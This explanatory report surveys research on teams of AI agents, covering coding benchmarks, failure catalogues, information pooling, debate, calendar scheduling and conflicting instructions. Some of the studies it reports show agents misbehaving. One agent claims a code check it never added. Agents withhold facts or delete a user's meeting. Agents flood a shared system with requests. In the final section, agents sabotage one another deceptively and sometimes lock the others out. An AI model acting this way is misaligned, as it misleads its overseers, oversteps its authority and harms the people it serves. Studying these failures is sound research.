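*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two agents can write code that works together. In each of its 652 tasks, built from 12 popular open-source libraries, two agents each add one new feature to the same program. The researchers checked that the features could coexist, but their own solutions for the two features conflicted in the code in 77% of tasks. Each agent works on a separate copy and can't see the other's, although either can send a message at any time. Software then merges the two copies, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their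 tests. For comparison, a single agent builds both features.

| Model | One agent | Two agents | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 27% |

The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which made almost no difference to their success. Pairs of GPT-5 agents succeeded in 27.9% of tasks whether or not they could communicate. Messages did help most models avoid editing the same lines, but code that merges without conflicts can still fail to work. When an agent's first message contained a plan, the two agents' copies of the code conflicted 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise.

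One failure shows how this can happen. The task involved a function in Jinja, a library that fills in templates for web pages. The function sorts items into groups, such as users by city. The first agent had to add an option, off by default, that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different groups. The second had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups.

Both options belonged in the same line of code, so the agents needed to agree on it. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. The first agent added its option with the correct setting, off. To prevent a clash, the second agent added both options, but reported that the first agent's option was on. The first agent did not correct this, and neither checked the other's code. The merged program failed its tests. One message stating the exact setting could have prevented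 the failure.

Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each a main cause. In 42% of them, the cause was a failure of expectation, where one agent had clearly described its work but the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. Another 32% were failures of commitment, where an agent didn't do what it had promised. In one run, an agent announced that it had added a check to the code, but the check was missing from the merged program. The other 26% were failures of communication, such as an agent asking which of two approaches to take and never receiving an answer. With only 50 runs, these shares are rough.

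The researchers suggest that training may contribute to the expectation failures. Developers train models to be sceptical of claims they can't verify. This is sensible when a user might be lying, but an agent that can't see its partner's copy has to rely on the partner's word. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Some of that decline may simply reflect more chances to fail. If each agent brought another feature and succeeded independently, a 69% success rate for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also became harder.

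The isolation makes CooperBench a hard test, because human programmers can usually read each other's code and test the combined version before they finish. The study didn't test human pairs under the same conditions, so it can't show that people would do better. Its scoring also doesn't reward speed, although two agents might finish sooner than one.

### A catalogue of failures

An earlier project, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), tried to list every common way that teams of agents fail. The researchers collected 1,642 records of runs by seven open-source systems on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts first read about 150 records, which averaged over 15,000 lines each, and labelled the failures they found without using a prepared list. The researchers then used these labels to define 14 types of failure in three groups.

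| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%), losing the conversation's history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
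| Checking the result | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one example of withheld information, a supervisor agent asked a phone agent to log in with an e-mail address. The phone agent had instructions showing that the username should be a phone number, but it reported only that the login had failed. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the attempts kept failing.

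Three experts tested the definitions by labelling the same records independently. After several rounds of discussion and revision, their agreement reached 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled the full collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77, and it found about 77% of the failures they had marked. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for teams of agents, found that different models can assign different detailed causes to the same failure, even with the same definitions. The percentages are therefore approximate, and a second chart by Cemri and colleagues shows the three groups at 37%, 31% and 31%.

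The catalogue also can't show how many failures a single agent would have avoided. An agent working alone can still repeat itself or disobey its instructions. The largest type of failure in the group for misalignment between agents is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which happens within one agent. Without it, that group falls from 32% of all failures to 19%.

The seven systems failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. They ran mostly on GPT-4o and other models from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. The rates come from benchmark tests, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov quote them as failure rates "in production".

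The types of failure may stay relevant for longer than the rates, though they don't all apply to agents with different owners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares the catalogue with failures among agents that serve separate principals and keep their own records. It finds no counterpart there for repeated steps, lost history or restarted conversations, and attributes those three failures to a shared process. Failing to ask for clarification is more serious between such agents. In the storm city, the weather service's agent can't look up what the roads authority's agent meant by "closed", so it has to ask.

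Diagnosing a particular fault can help improve a system's performance. In ChatDev, which imitates a software company, the agent acting as product chief was ending discussions before the agent acting as chief executive had agreed. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, and the success rate rose by 9.4%.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Larger teams have done better at work that needs little coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The company gave 45 agents the same instructions, their own computers and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

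With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws, more than ten times the 21 that the independent agents found. But the team also used 27 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes), while the independent agents used 6.5 million. Per million tokens, the team found about ten flaws and the independent agents found about three.

The two groups also searched different areas. The independent agents had to stay within the core of each project, while about half of the flaws the team found were outside it. The team found roughly 133 flaws in the core, or about five per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable with the independent agents' rate of three per million. This may slightly understate the team's rate, since it used some of its 27 million tokens to search outside the core.

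Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, and Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary. However, the team found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, and missed only nine that they found. A company that had already run the team's search would gain little from adding the independent one, although those nine flaws might include a dangerous one.

The team's main advantage was the freedom to choose where to look. Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. To find out how much the forum contributed, researchers would have to give independent agents the same freedom and the same number of tokens.

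### Building a game together

When agents search for flaws, a flaw that one agent misses doesn't spoil another's findings, but agents building a program together depend on one another's work. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. It tested five models and measured how the agents combined their work.

Programmers propose changes to a shared program through pull requests, and a change takes effect only when somebody merges it. The share of requests merged therefore indicates how much of the agents' work reached the game. The second measure, code sharing, is the average proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight on files where the agent wrote more itself. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another of the same length, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.9 × 0.1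 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. A score of zero means that the agent worked alone.

| Model | Requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large teams | Agents edited the same files, and their changes often clashed |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Low, since agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but most were never completed. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this largely by working separately. This can be reasonable, since human programmers also divide a project into parts with separate owners, but it becomes a problem when a change affects several parts at once.

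Teams with assigned roles, or with one agent as chief executive, did not do much better than teams that were simply told to work together. In ChatDev, by contrast, results improved when the researchers gave the chief executive more power in order to fix a fault they had already found. A hierarchy may help only when it addresses a problem the team actually has.

All the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people, and the controls were hard to understand. The two measures describe how smoothly the agents worked, so a team could score well on both and still build a bad game. Anthropic also doesn't report what a single agent could have built in the same time.

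In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same moment, and 18 of them each created a separate line of work with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". More communication might not solve this problem. If the storm city's agents all start from the same model and the same alert, they may also all begin with the same underpass.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

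Cemri and colleagues argue that better models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy" of these failures, because even an organisation of capable people can fail if its structure is bad (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026).

The results for different models partly support both sides. In the game experiment, newer models completed far more of their work than older ones. Groups of stronger models are also better at combining facts scattered among their members. The five models in CooperBench all date from 2025, so their losses may overstate the problem today.

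However, models that are better at working alone aren't reliably better at working together. MiniMax-M2 was much better than Qwen3-Coder at building both features alone, but the two models did about equally well in pairs. Sonnet 5 shared code more successfully than Mythos Preview, although it isn't clear which part of its training made the difference. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't naturally emerge from greater intelligence, but a safer conclusion is that the two can improve at different rates.

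Agents can ignore advice even when it comes from a stronger model. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studies agents that can consult such a model. When the decision to consult came from outside the agent, many failed software repairs involved advice that the agent had ignored. This was less common on a second set of tasks.

Better models also weaken the case for having a team. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every arrangement, including alone. If a single agent can soon do the whole job, even a well-coordinated team may offer only speed. The evidence so far is thin. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on the failures of agents, only two of which focused mainly on coordination.

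### Work that suits a team

A team is most likely to help when the work divides into parts that agents can do separately, one agent would cover too little, and somebody can check and combine the results with little effort. Financial research and the search for software flaws meet these conditions fairly well. A single agent is usually better when each step depends on the last, when the parts must fit together exactly, or when it already does the job well.

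By this standard, the storm city should use several agents to read residents' posts. Each could take one district, and a mistake about Riverside wouldn't affect the report on Old Town. An orchestrator could then compare the reports and remove repeats. Closing Mill Bridge is more like the planning tasks, because confirming the closure time, putting up the diversion and warning drivers have to happen in the right order. A single agent with access to all three systems would probably make fewer mistakes there than several agents would.

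The city may not have that choice, because the roads authority controls the bridge and may refuse to give another organisation's agent access to it. The traffic agent and the messaging agent then need to exchange the exact details of the closure, which the two agents working on Jinja failed to do with their setting. Before the warning goes out, software should compare its text with the bridge's actual settings, so that the duty officer doesn't have to rely on either agent's report that the work is done.

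## Experiments on how groups of agents pool information

The pairs of programming agents mostly failed over details that one agent had already described to the other. But in an emergency, an agent may have a fact that looks unimportant until it is combined with what another agent knows. Researchers test whether groups combine such facts by giving each agent different information and comparing the group's decision with that of a single agent that has all of it.

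### Facts that only one agent has

The psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile task in 1985 to study human groups. Facts known to every member favour a wrong option, while facts known to only one member point to the right one. Members don't know which of their facts the others lack.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted the task for agents in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one example, four agents choose where to send evacuees.

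| Fact | Who has it | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies | All four agents | Favours West City |
| East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers | All four agents | Favours East Town |
| North Hill has a school without privacy, and a mudslide blocks the trails but not the driveway | All four agents | Counts against North Hill |
| The river is just below the bridge | Agent 1 | Rules out West City when combined with agent 2's fact |
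| A dam upstream is about to release water | Agent 2 | Rules out West City when combined with agent 1's fact |
| A supply truck was heading for the tunnel | Agent 3 | Rules out East Town when combined with agent 4's fact |
| A massive fire is blocking the supply truck | Agent 4 | Rules out East Town when combined with agent 3's fact |

North Hill is the right answer, but no agent can work this out alone. Agent 1 has little reason to mention that the river is still below the bridge unless it learns about the dam.

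Li and colleagues first gave three tasks of this kind to groups of people and to groups of GPT-4.1 agents. Before discussion, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time and the agents 0.8%. After discussion, the figures rose to 38.5% for people and 23.3% for the agents. When every member had all the facts from the start, people chose correctly 60.4% of the time and the agents 73.3%. The agents were therefore better than people at reasoning from complete information, but worse at pooling it through discussion.

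Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts. The best groups, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups did.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on newer models, with 400 episodes for each. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two investments, and then voted. Groups running on Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, gave the right option a majority (at least three votes) in about 85% of episodes. Groups running on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with every fact was right almost every time. The other models' scores are very low, since four agents that each tossed a coin would reach a correct majority 31% of the time.

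The scores look more like one large jump than a steady rise, although Anthropic concludes that performance rises with intelligence. Mythos 5's results show that agents can do much better at this task, though it isn't clear why. Groups of Mythos 5 agents still failed in about one episode in seven, so giving one agent all the facts remains better wherever the city can do it.

### Getting agents to share their facts

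Groups could fail because agents don't share their facts or because they don't use the facts that others share. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues had the harness attach all of each agent's information to its first message. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 groups and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash groups. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the groups had failed mainly because agents didn't share what they knew.

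Instructing GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy to only 47% on the three original tasks. Adding a "secretary" agent that summarised each round raised accuracy to only 24% on the 18 tasks, because the secretary couldn't summarise facts that no agent had mentioned.

The storm city's weather agent may have thousands of readings, too many to attach to every message. A procedure that shares less information could suit it better. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason why the leading option may be wrong. The agents then summarise the evidence and vote. GPT-4.1 groups scored 80% with this procedure, and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups scored 73%.

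The size of these gains is uncertain because the starting scores are oddly low. GPT-4.1 groups scored 4% on the 18 tasks but 32% across the 58 tasks designed for groups of four. A rise from 32% to 80% would still be large. The more serious limitation is that each agent has only a few facts to choose from, whereas a weather agent would first have to recognise which of its thousands of readings matter to the others.

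Assigning an agent to disagree is less reliable. Doing so raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23% to 49% but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 89% to 31%. A city would have to test this with its own model, and again after every upgrade.

The harness can also control who speaks. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), each agent reports the probability it gives to each option after every message. If the agents disagree, the controller can prompt the one furthest from the group to explain its view. If the discussion becomes repetitive, the controller can prompt the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. Babu and colleagues report higher accuracy than with fixed speaking turns across 12 models. Their statistical guarantee covers a discussion-quality score, based on factors such as how much the agents repeat themselves, but not the correctness of the answer.

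### A scout that lies

Agents also need to detect false information. Anthropic tested this with a listener agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, but could not observe the routes itself. Four scripted scouts sent it partly overlapping reports. One scout lied at a fixed rate about matters that affected the decision, and nobody warned the listener that any scout might be unreliable.

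Anthropic compared the listener with two simple rules. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports. "Learn who lies" excludes the liar once its contradictions with two other scouts have exposed it. Suppose traffic moves at 30 kilometres an hour on the hill road and 25 on the river road. Two scouts correctly report 30 for the hill road, but the liar reports 0. The average is 20, so "trust everyone" picks the river road. Once "learn who lies" has identified the liar, it uses only the two correct reports and picks the hill road.

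As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the second rule.

This is encouraging, but the test is easier than many real cases because the overlap eventually exposes the liar. If the storm city had only one camera at the Mill Street underpass, no other camera could contradict a false report from it. A liar could also send accurate reports all afternoon and lie only at the most important moment.

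### Why general scepticism is not a solution

Training agents to be more sceptical of every report would protect them from a scout that lies, but would also make them more likely to dismiss the only agent that has a decisive fact.

Suppose the agents choosing where to send evacuees believe the odds are 4 to 1 that the bridge to West City will stay open. Agent 2 then reports that the dam is about to release water. If the others consider this report ten times as likely when the bridge is going to flood as when it isn't, the odds fall to 4 to 10, or a 29% chance that the bridge stays open, and they avoid it. If they are more sceptical and consider the report only three times as likely, the odds fall to 4 to 3, or a 57% chance, and they send people across.

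Anthropic draws the same conclusion and argues that trust should depend on the source and the situation. Courts, for example, give less weight to witnesses with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. Agents don't yet have similar institutions, and many have no reputation to lose.

It helps to distinguish a report that others contradict from one that nobody else could have checked. In the scout test, other scouts had information about the same routes. Only agent 2 had any information about the dam, so the others' silence was no evidence against its report. The sensible response is to ask agent 2 for its source and call the dam's operator, which might take two minutes.

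### Compromising with an expert

A lone agent should find it easier to persuade the others if they already know it is the expert. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using exercises from research on human teams. In one exercise, four agents had to rank 15 items by their importance for survival after a crash on the Moon. One agent had expert information about all the items, and in some runs the researchers told the others which agent it was.

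| Exercise | Extra error compared with the expert alone, expert not identified | Extra error, expert identified |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the Moon | 79% | 82% |
| Survival at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Choosing a student president | 99% | 74% |

Identifying the expert made no clear difference in any of the exercises. In one discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits already controlled the temperature. Another agent accepted that there were arguments on both sides and proposed eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, groups that compromised more did significantly worse, and groups that deferred to the expert did better.

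Compromise does more harm in larger groups. Suppose the weather agent correctly predicts that the river will reach 4.6 metres, above the 4.2-metre bank at Mill Bridge, while three less informed agents each predict 4.0. The average is 4.15, so the group expects no flood. With seven less informed agents, the average falls to about 4.08. Pappu and colleagues also found that larger groups did worse relative to their expert.

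Averaging also limits the damage from a saboteur. If the true level were 4.0 and the weather agent falsely reported 4.6, the group of four would again settle on 4.15 and correctly expect no flood. When the researchers told one agent to sabotage a group, the group's ranking got only slightly worse.

These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small, old models. Pappu and colleagues also gave stronger models five academic tests, and those results are more favourable than their summary suggests. They write that teams lost up to 41.1% even when they knew who the expert was, but that figure comes from teams that did not know. Those teams scored 28% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, 41.1% less than the 47.5% they could have scored by choosing a correct member's answer whenever there was one. Teams that knew the expert scored 36%, above the best single model's 29%, and also beat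 the best single model on three of the other four tests. However, the researchers identified the expert on each question from the models' actual results, which a city would not have during a storm.

### Debates that silence a correct minority

In a debate, agents read one another's answers and reasoning, then revise their own. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten groups of three agents on common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics, comparing the majority vote before and after two rounds of debate. Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test, although many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The largest drop was from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama agent and two weaker Mistral agents.

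More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than from a wrong answer to a right one. An agent with the right answer was most likely to abandon it when nobody else agreed. Some doubt is reasonable in that position, because the majority of a competent group is usually right. But these agents could read the others' reasoning, and often failed to find the flaw in it. Instructing the agents to maximise a payoff for correct answers did not solve the problem.

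Conformity isn't the only reason agents abandon correct answers. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents running on the model Ministral did so 70% of the time after reading others' reasoning on hard mathematics problems. Yet agreement within these groups was lower after debate (42%) than when each agent reviewed only its own work (55%), so the agents can't simply have been joining a majority. The extra text may have disrupted their reasoning.

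*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) tests how much the content of a debate matters. Some agents received their peers' answers, some received only their own earlier answers, and others received answers to unrelated questions. On mathematics problems, the unrelated answers worked about as well as an agent's own. Reviewing an answer improved results by as much as 18 percentage points, and the results of debate were within 3 points of those from review. Most of the benefit usually credited to debate therefore seems to come from agents reviewing their answers. The storm city's agents could get that benefit by checking their own estimates before they read anyone else's.

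### Copies of the same model

Groups made up of copies of one model often start with little disagreement. Bertalanič and Fortuna measure this with a formula from survey statistics:

effective size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is how closely their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for complete agreement. On difficult multiple-choice questions, ρ was about 0.97 before the agents communicated. At that level, thirty agents have an effective size of 30 ÷ 29.13, or about 1.03, and provide hardly more variety than one.

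Thirty agents worked on hard mathematics problems whose answers could be any number. They gave the equivalent of six different answers when each agent reviewed only its own work, and 1.8 after a debate. These results come mainly from a small model, and a fall in variety is harmless if all the agents converge on the right answer.

Copies can also make similar choices when there is no right answer. Besides the 18 of 30 agents that chose the same name for their line of work, Anthropic found several agents that, in separate runs, titled their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though the instructions hadn't suggested a subject. When a group had to create "something impressive", more than half of the agents built one of two kinds of program.

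This similarity becomes dangerous when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, sending up to 30 a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Residents' assistants could do the same to the storm city's shelter booking service. Anthropic expects less similarity outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models.

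Discussion can also spread one agent's bias. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) asked groups of four agents to score job applicants and instructed one agent to favour stereotypical choices. The bias spread to the other agents and remained after the researchers removed the agent that introduced it. This seems to conflict with the finding that groups resist a saboteur. The results may differ because the saboteur argued for the worst possible ranking, which the others could easily recognise as wrong, while the biased agent made smaller changes that looked reasonable. A city that disconnects a faulty agent should therefore also recheck the conclusions other agents reached while it was connected.

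### Conventions that nobody chose

Groups can also settle on a common rule without discussing one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a naming game with 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last five turns and wasn't told that it belonged to a larger group.

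Every group eventually settled on a single name. With three of the four models tested, this took about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Groups settled on some names far more often than others, even when individual agents had no detectable preference. In one version, agents chose between Q and M. On their first turn, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. After a match they almost always kept the same name, and after a mismatch they almost always switched. The bias appeared after two mismatches in a row. Agents that had started with M then chose M 85% of the time, while agents that had started with Q returned to Q only 45% of the time. Over many turns, this difference moved the group towards M.

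The researchers then added agents that always used the losing name. The share of these agents needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had adopted. The 2% result, a single agent in a group of 48, came from agents that kept a record of only three turns, so they soon lost all trace of the old convention.

Agents might resist a convention such as treating "red" as grounds for closing a bridge, because it has consequences that an arbitrary choice of letter does not. Still, the storm city's agents could drift towards a shared meaning of "red" that no organisation approved. Comparing how they use such terms with the written definitions every few weeks would be an easy way to detect this.

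### Whether mixing models helps

The obvious remedy for excessive similarity is to use models from different companies. Several groups of researchers have measured its effects, with mixed results.

The best evidence for mixed groups comes from tests with a right answer. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that on formal logic problems, a mixed group of eight agents scored up to 14 percentage points higher than eight agents all running the best single model. But a weak member can cancel out this benefit. When Wynn and colleagues replaced one of three Llama agents with a Mistral agent, the group's accuracy on general knowledge fell from 62% to 52% before any debate.

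Mixing also helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated link between them. Ganesh and colleagues found that mixed groups still had the problems seen in groups of copies of one model, and attribute this to blind spots the models share.

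In open-ended work, whether mixing models increases variety depends on what researchers count as variety. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that mixing restored a range of ideas in groups where some members had more authority, though it tested only five topics for each arrangement. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026), members of mixed groups developed more distinct patterns of behaviour. But *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), which had only three mixed runs, found that mixed groups ended with less variety than single-model groups for two models and about as much for a third. More variety also doesn't guarantee better results. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), mixed groups made more varied guesses in a coordination game but did not perform better.

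It is also unclear how similar different models are to begin with. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 models on open-ended requests and found strikingly similar answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, which makes any two answers to the same request look similar. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

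Mixing models is therefore worth trying when the candidates are about equally good and the city has checked that they make different mistakes. A water sensor would probably be a more useful second check on the underpass than another language model, because it doesn't depend on the photograph.

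## Experiments on agents that serve different people

The agents in the hidden-profile experiments shared a goal and had no reason to withhold what they knew. When agents serve different people, a fact that would help the group, such as a hospital appointment, may be private, and a result that suits one person may be bad for another. Researchers have tested such agents on arranging meetings, working on a shared program, and buying and selling.

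### Arranging a meeting

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), Chugh, Singh and colleagues at the University of Washington had agents schedule meetings, a job people usually do by e-mail. In one scenario, between one and seven students each want half an hour with a professor. In the other, the professor calls a single staff meeting with between one and seven teaching assistants. Each person has an agent with access to that person's calendar, and every case has several solutions. The researchers ran each case ten times with all the agents on GPT-5.4 and ten times with one agent, usually the professor's, on Claude Opus 4.8. A run succeeded only if the agents agreed on the times and kept every appointment already in the calendars.

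All the agents in this part of the study were honest. With one student, individual meetings almost always succeeded, but with five students the success rate was only 60% for both mixes. The professor's agent typically gave out times as requests arrived and did not revisit them. Suppose Ana can come on Monday or Tuesday, and Ben only on Monday. If Ana asks first and gets Monday, Ben gets no meeting, even though moving Ana to Tuesday would have suited both. Some students' agents made room for the professor by deleting a meeting with the student's own adviser.

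Successful runs could also waste many messages. GPT-5.4 agents booked a meeting between two people in all ten runs, but they exchanged an average of 162 messages per run. After booking the meeting, they kept acknowledging each other's messages. One agent confirmed the time, the other thanked it, the first acknowledged the thanks, and neither had a rule for stopping. The average was 19 messages when Opus was the professor's agent.

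The staff meeting was harder because one time had to suit everybody, and the result depended heavily on how the harness stored conversations. By default, the harness gave the professor's agent a separate session for each assistant. A session is one running conversation, and the model can use only the text inside it. The Opus agent usually began by asking all the assistants when they were free, but their answers arrived in separate sessions, so it never had them in one place. Sometimes the agents kept exchanging proposals without agreeing, which computer scientists call a livelock. In other runs they produced a split booking, in which assistants had different times in their calendars for the same meeting.

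When the professor's conversations ran in separate sessions, the mix with Opus failed every run with three or more assistants. When the harness put them all into one shared session, success with seven assistants rose from 0% to 90%. The models and the task were the same, so a test with only separate sessions would have badly underestimated what these agents could do.

GPT-5.4 handled separate sessions better because it used a cruder method, picking a time that suited the professor and asking each assistant to confirm it. This worked if the first guess suited everyone, but if one assistant had a clash, the agents often couldn't find another time.

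Chugh and colleagues also tried a group channel that delivered every message to all the agents in the same order. These are the results with five assistants:

| How the agents communicated | Success, GPT-5.4 only | Messages per run | Success, mix with Opus | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions | 30% | 242 | 0% | 111 |
| Shared session | 50% | 237 | 80% | 185 |
| Group channel | 60% | 10 | 80% | 46 |

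Across group sizes, the channel cut traffic by a factor of 20 to 25 for GPT-5.4 and 3 to 10 for the mix with Opus. It didn't always raise success, and larger groups with Opus did worse in the channel than with a shared session. The channel puts messages in order, but it can't make an agent read the latest one before finishing its reply. For example, Alice's agent proposes Tuesday, Bob's accepts, and Cara's asks for Wednesday. Bob's agent then switches to Wednesday to suit Cara while Cara's is switching to Tuesday to suit the others, so they still disagree.

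Ten runs are enough to establish the largest difference, between 0 out of 10 and 9 out of 10, because the same success rate would almost never produce both results by chance. They are too few to distinguish a success rate of 50% from one of 60%, and even 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 55%. The explanations are less certain than the rates because language models sorted and summarised the transcripts, and a person checked only selected findings against the original messages.

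### Meetings that cost too much

Agents can also succeed in scheduling a meeting but make the wrong person rearrange their calendar. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures this on 90 tasks. In each task, five agents manage five people's calendars and schedule five meetings that arrive one after another, each for three of the people. Each calendar has 16 slots and is already fairly full, so an agent may have to move an errand or an earlier meeting. Every move carries a penalty, and in half the tasks the penalty for moving some errands is up to three times that for others. For comparison, a conventional program with access to all the calendars finds the schedule with the lowest total penalty.

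The seven models scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings and sent only three or four messages for each, compared with hundreds in the Washington experiments. They probably sent fewer because the harness ended the discussion of each meeting by moving the agents from a phase for talking to one for entering the time. The studies also used different models and calendars, which may explain part of the gap.

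Most models incurred somewhat higher costs than necessary. When costs varied, GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest average excess cost, at 1.49 per game, against 0.24 to 0.59 for the others. It also spread the burden least evenly, although it was among the best at keeping calendars private. Zou and colleagues argue that these results are connected, because an agent that won't disclose how hard an appointment is to move gives the others no reason to move something else. By contrast, when all moves cost the same, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest excess cost and revealed the most about its users' calendars.

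The connection isn't strict, because Llama 4 Maverick combined low excess cost with little leakage when costs varied. But it scheduled only 77% of its meetings, and unscheduled meetings add nothing to this measure of cost. The leakage figures are rough because they come mainly from asking the agents what they had inferred about other people's calendars. A separate check of the messages found more leakage than the agents reported.

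Agents may also fail to argue for the person they serve. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* gives an assistant scores showing how much its user likes each time of day, then has another agent request a meeting. Leading models completed most tasks but often accepted a worse time than they could have obtained. Explicitly telling them to act in the user's best interest helped, but Microsoft found that they still performed well below what a trustworthy assistant should achieve.

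A single agent could instead serve everybody, which would remove the messages between agents but leave the competing interests. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests how a single agent handles conflicting instructions from people with different levels of authority. In 368 such cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow a requirement from the person with the highest authority 33% of the time, GPT-5.2 26% and Gemini 3 Pro 11%. The agents also successfully arranged fewer meetings when people disclosed only part of their availability. A city that put the weather service, the roads authority and the flood officer in charge of one agent could therefore expect some of the same disputes as if each had its own.

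### Three agents and one program

Anthropic tested what happens when no outcome can satisfy all the principals, unlike in calendar scheduling, where some time usually suits everyone. It gave three copies of the same model access to one Python program and told each copy to convert it to a different language. At the start, the copies had no information about one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

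Every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. The agents undid one another's work and protected their own, and their interference became steadily more aggressive and deceptive. Nobody had instructed them to do harm. This is conflict in the sense used by the theory described earlier, and it came entirely from instructions that were each reasonable on their own.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

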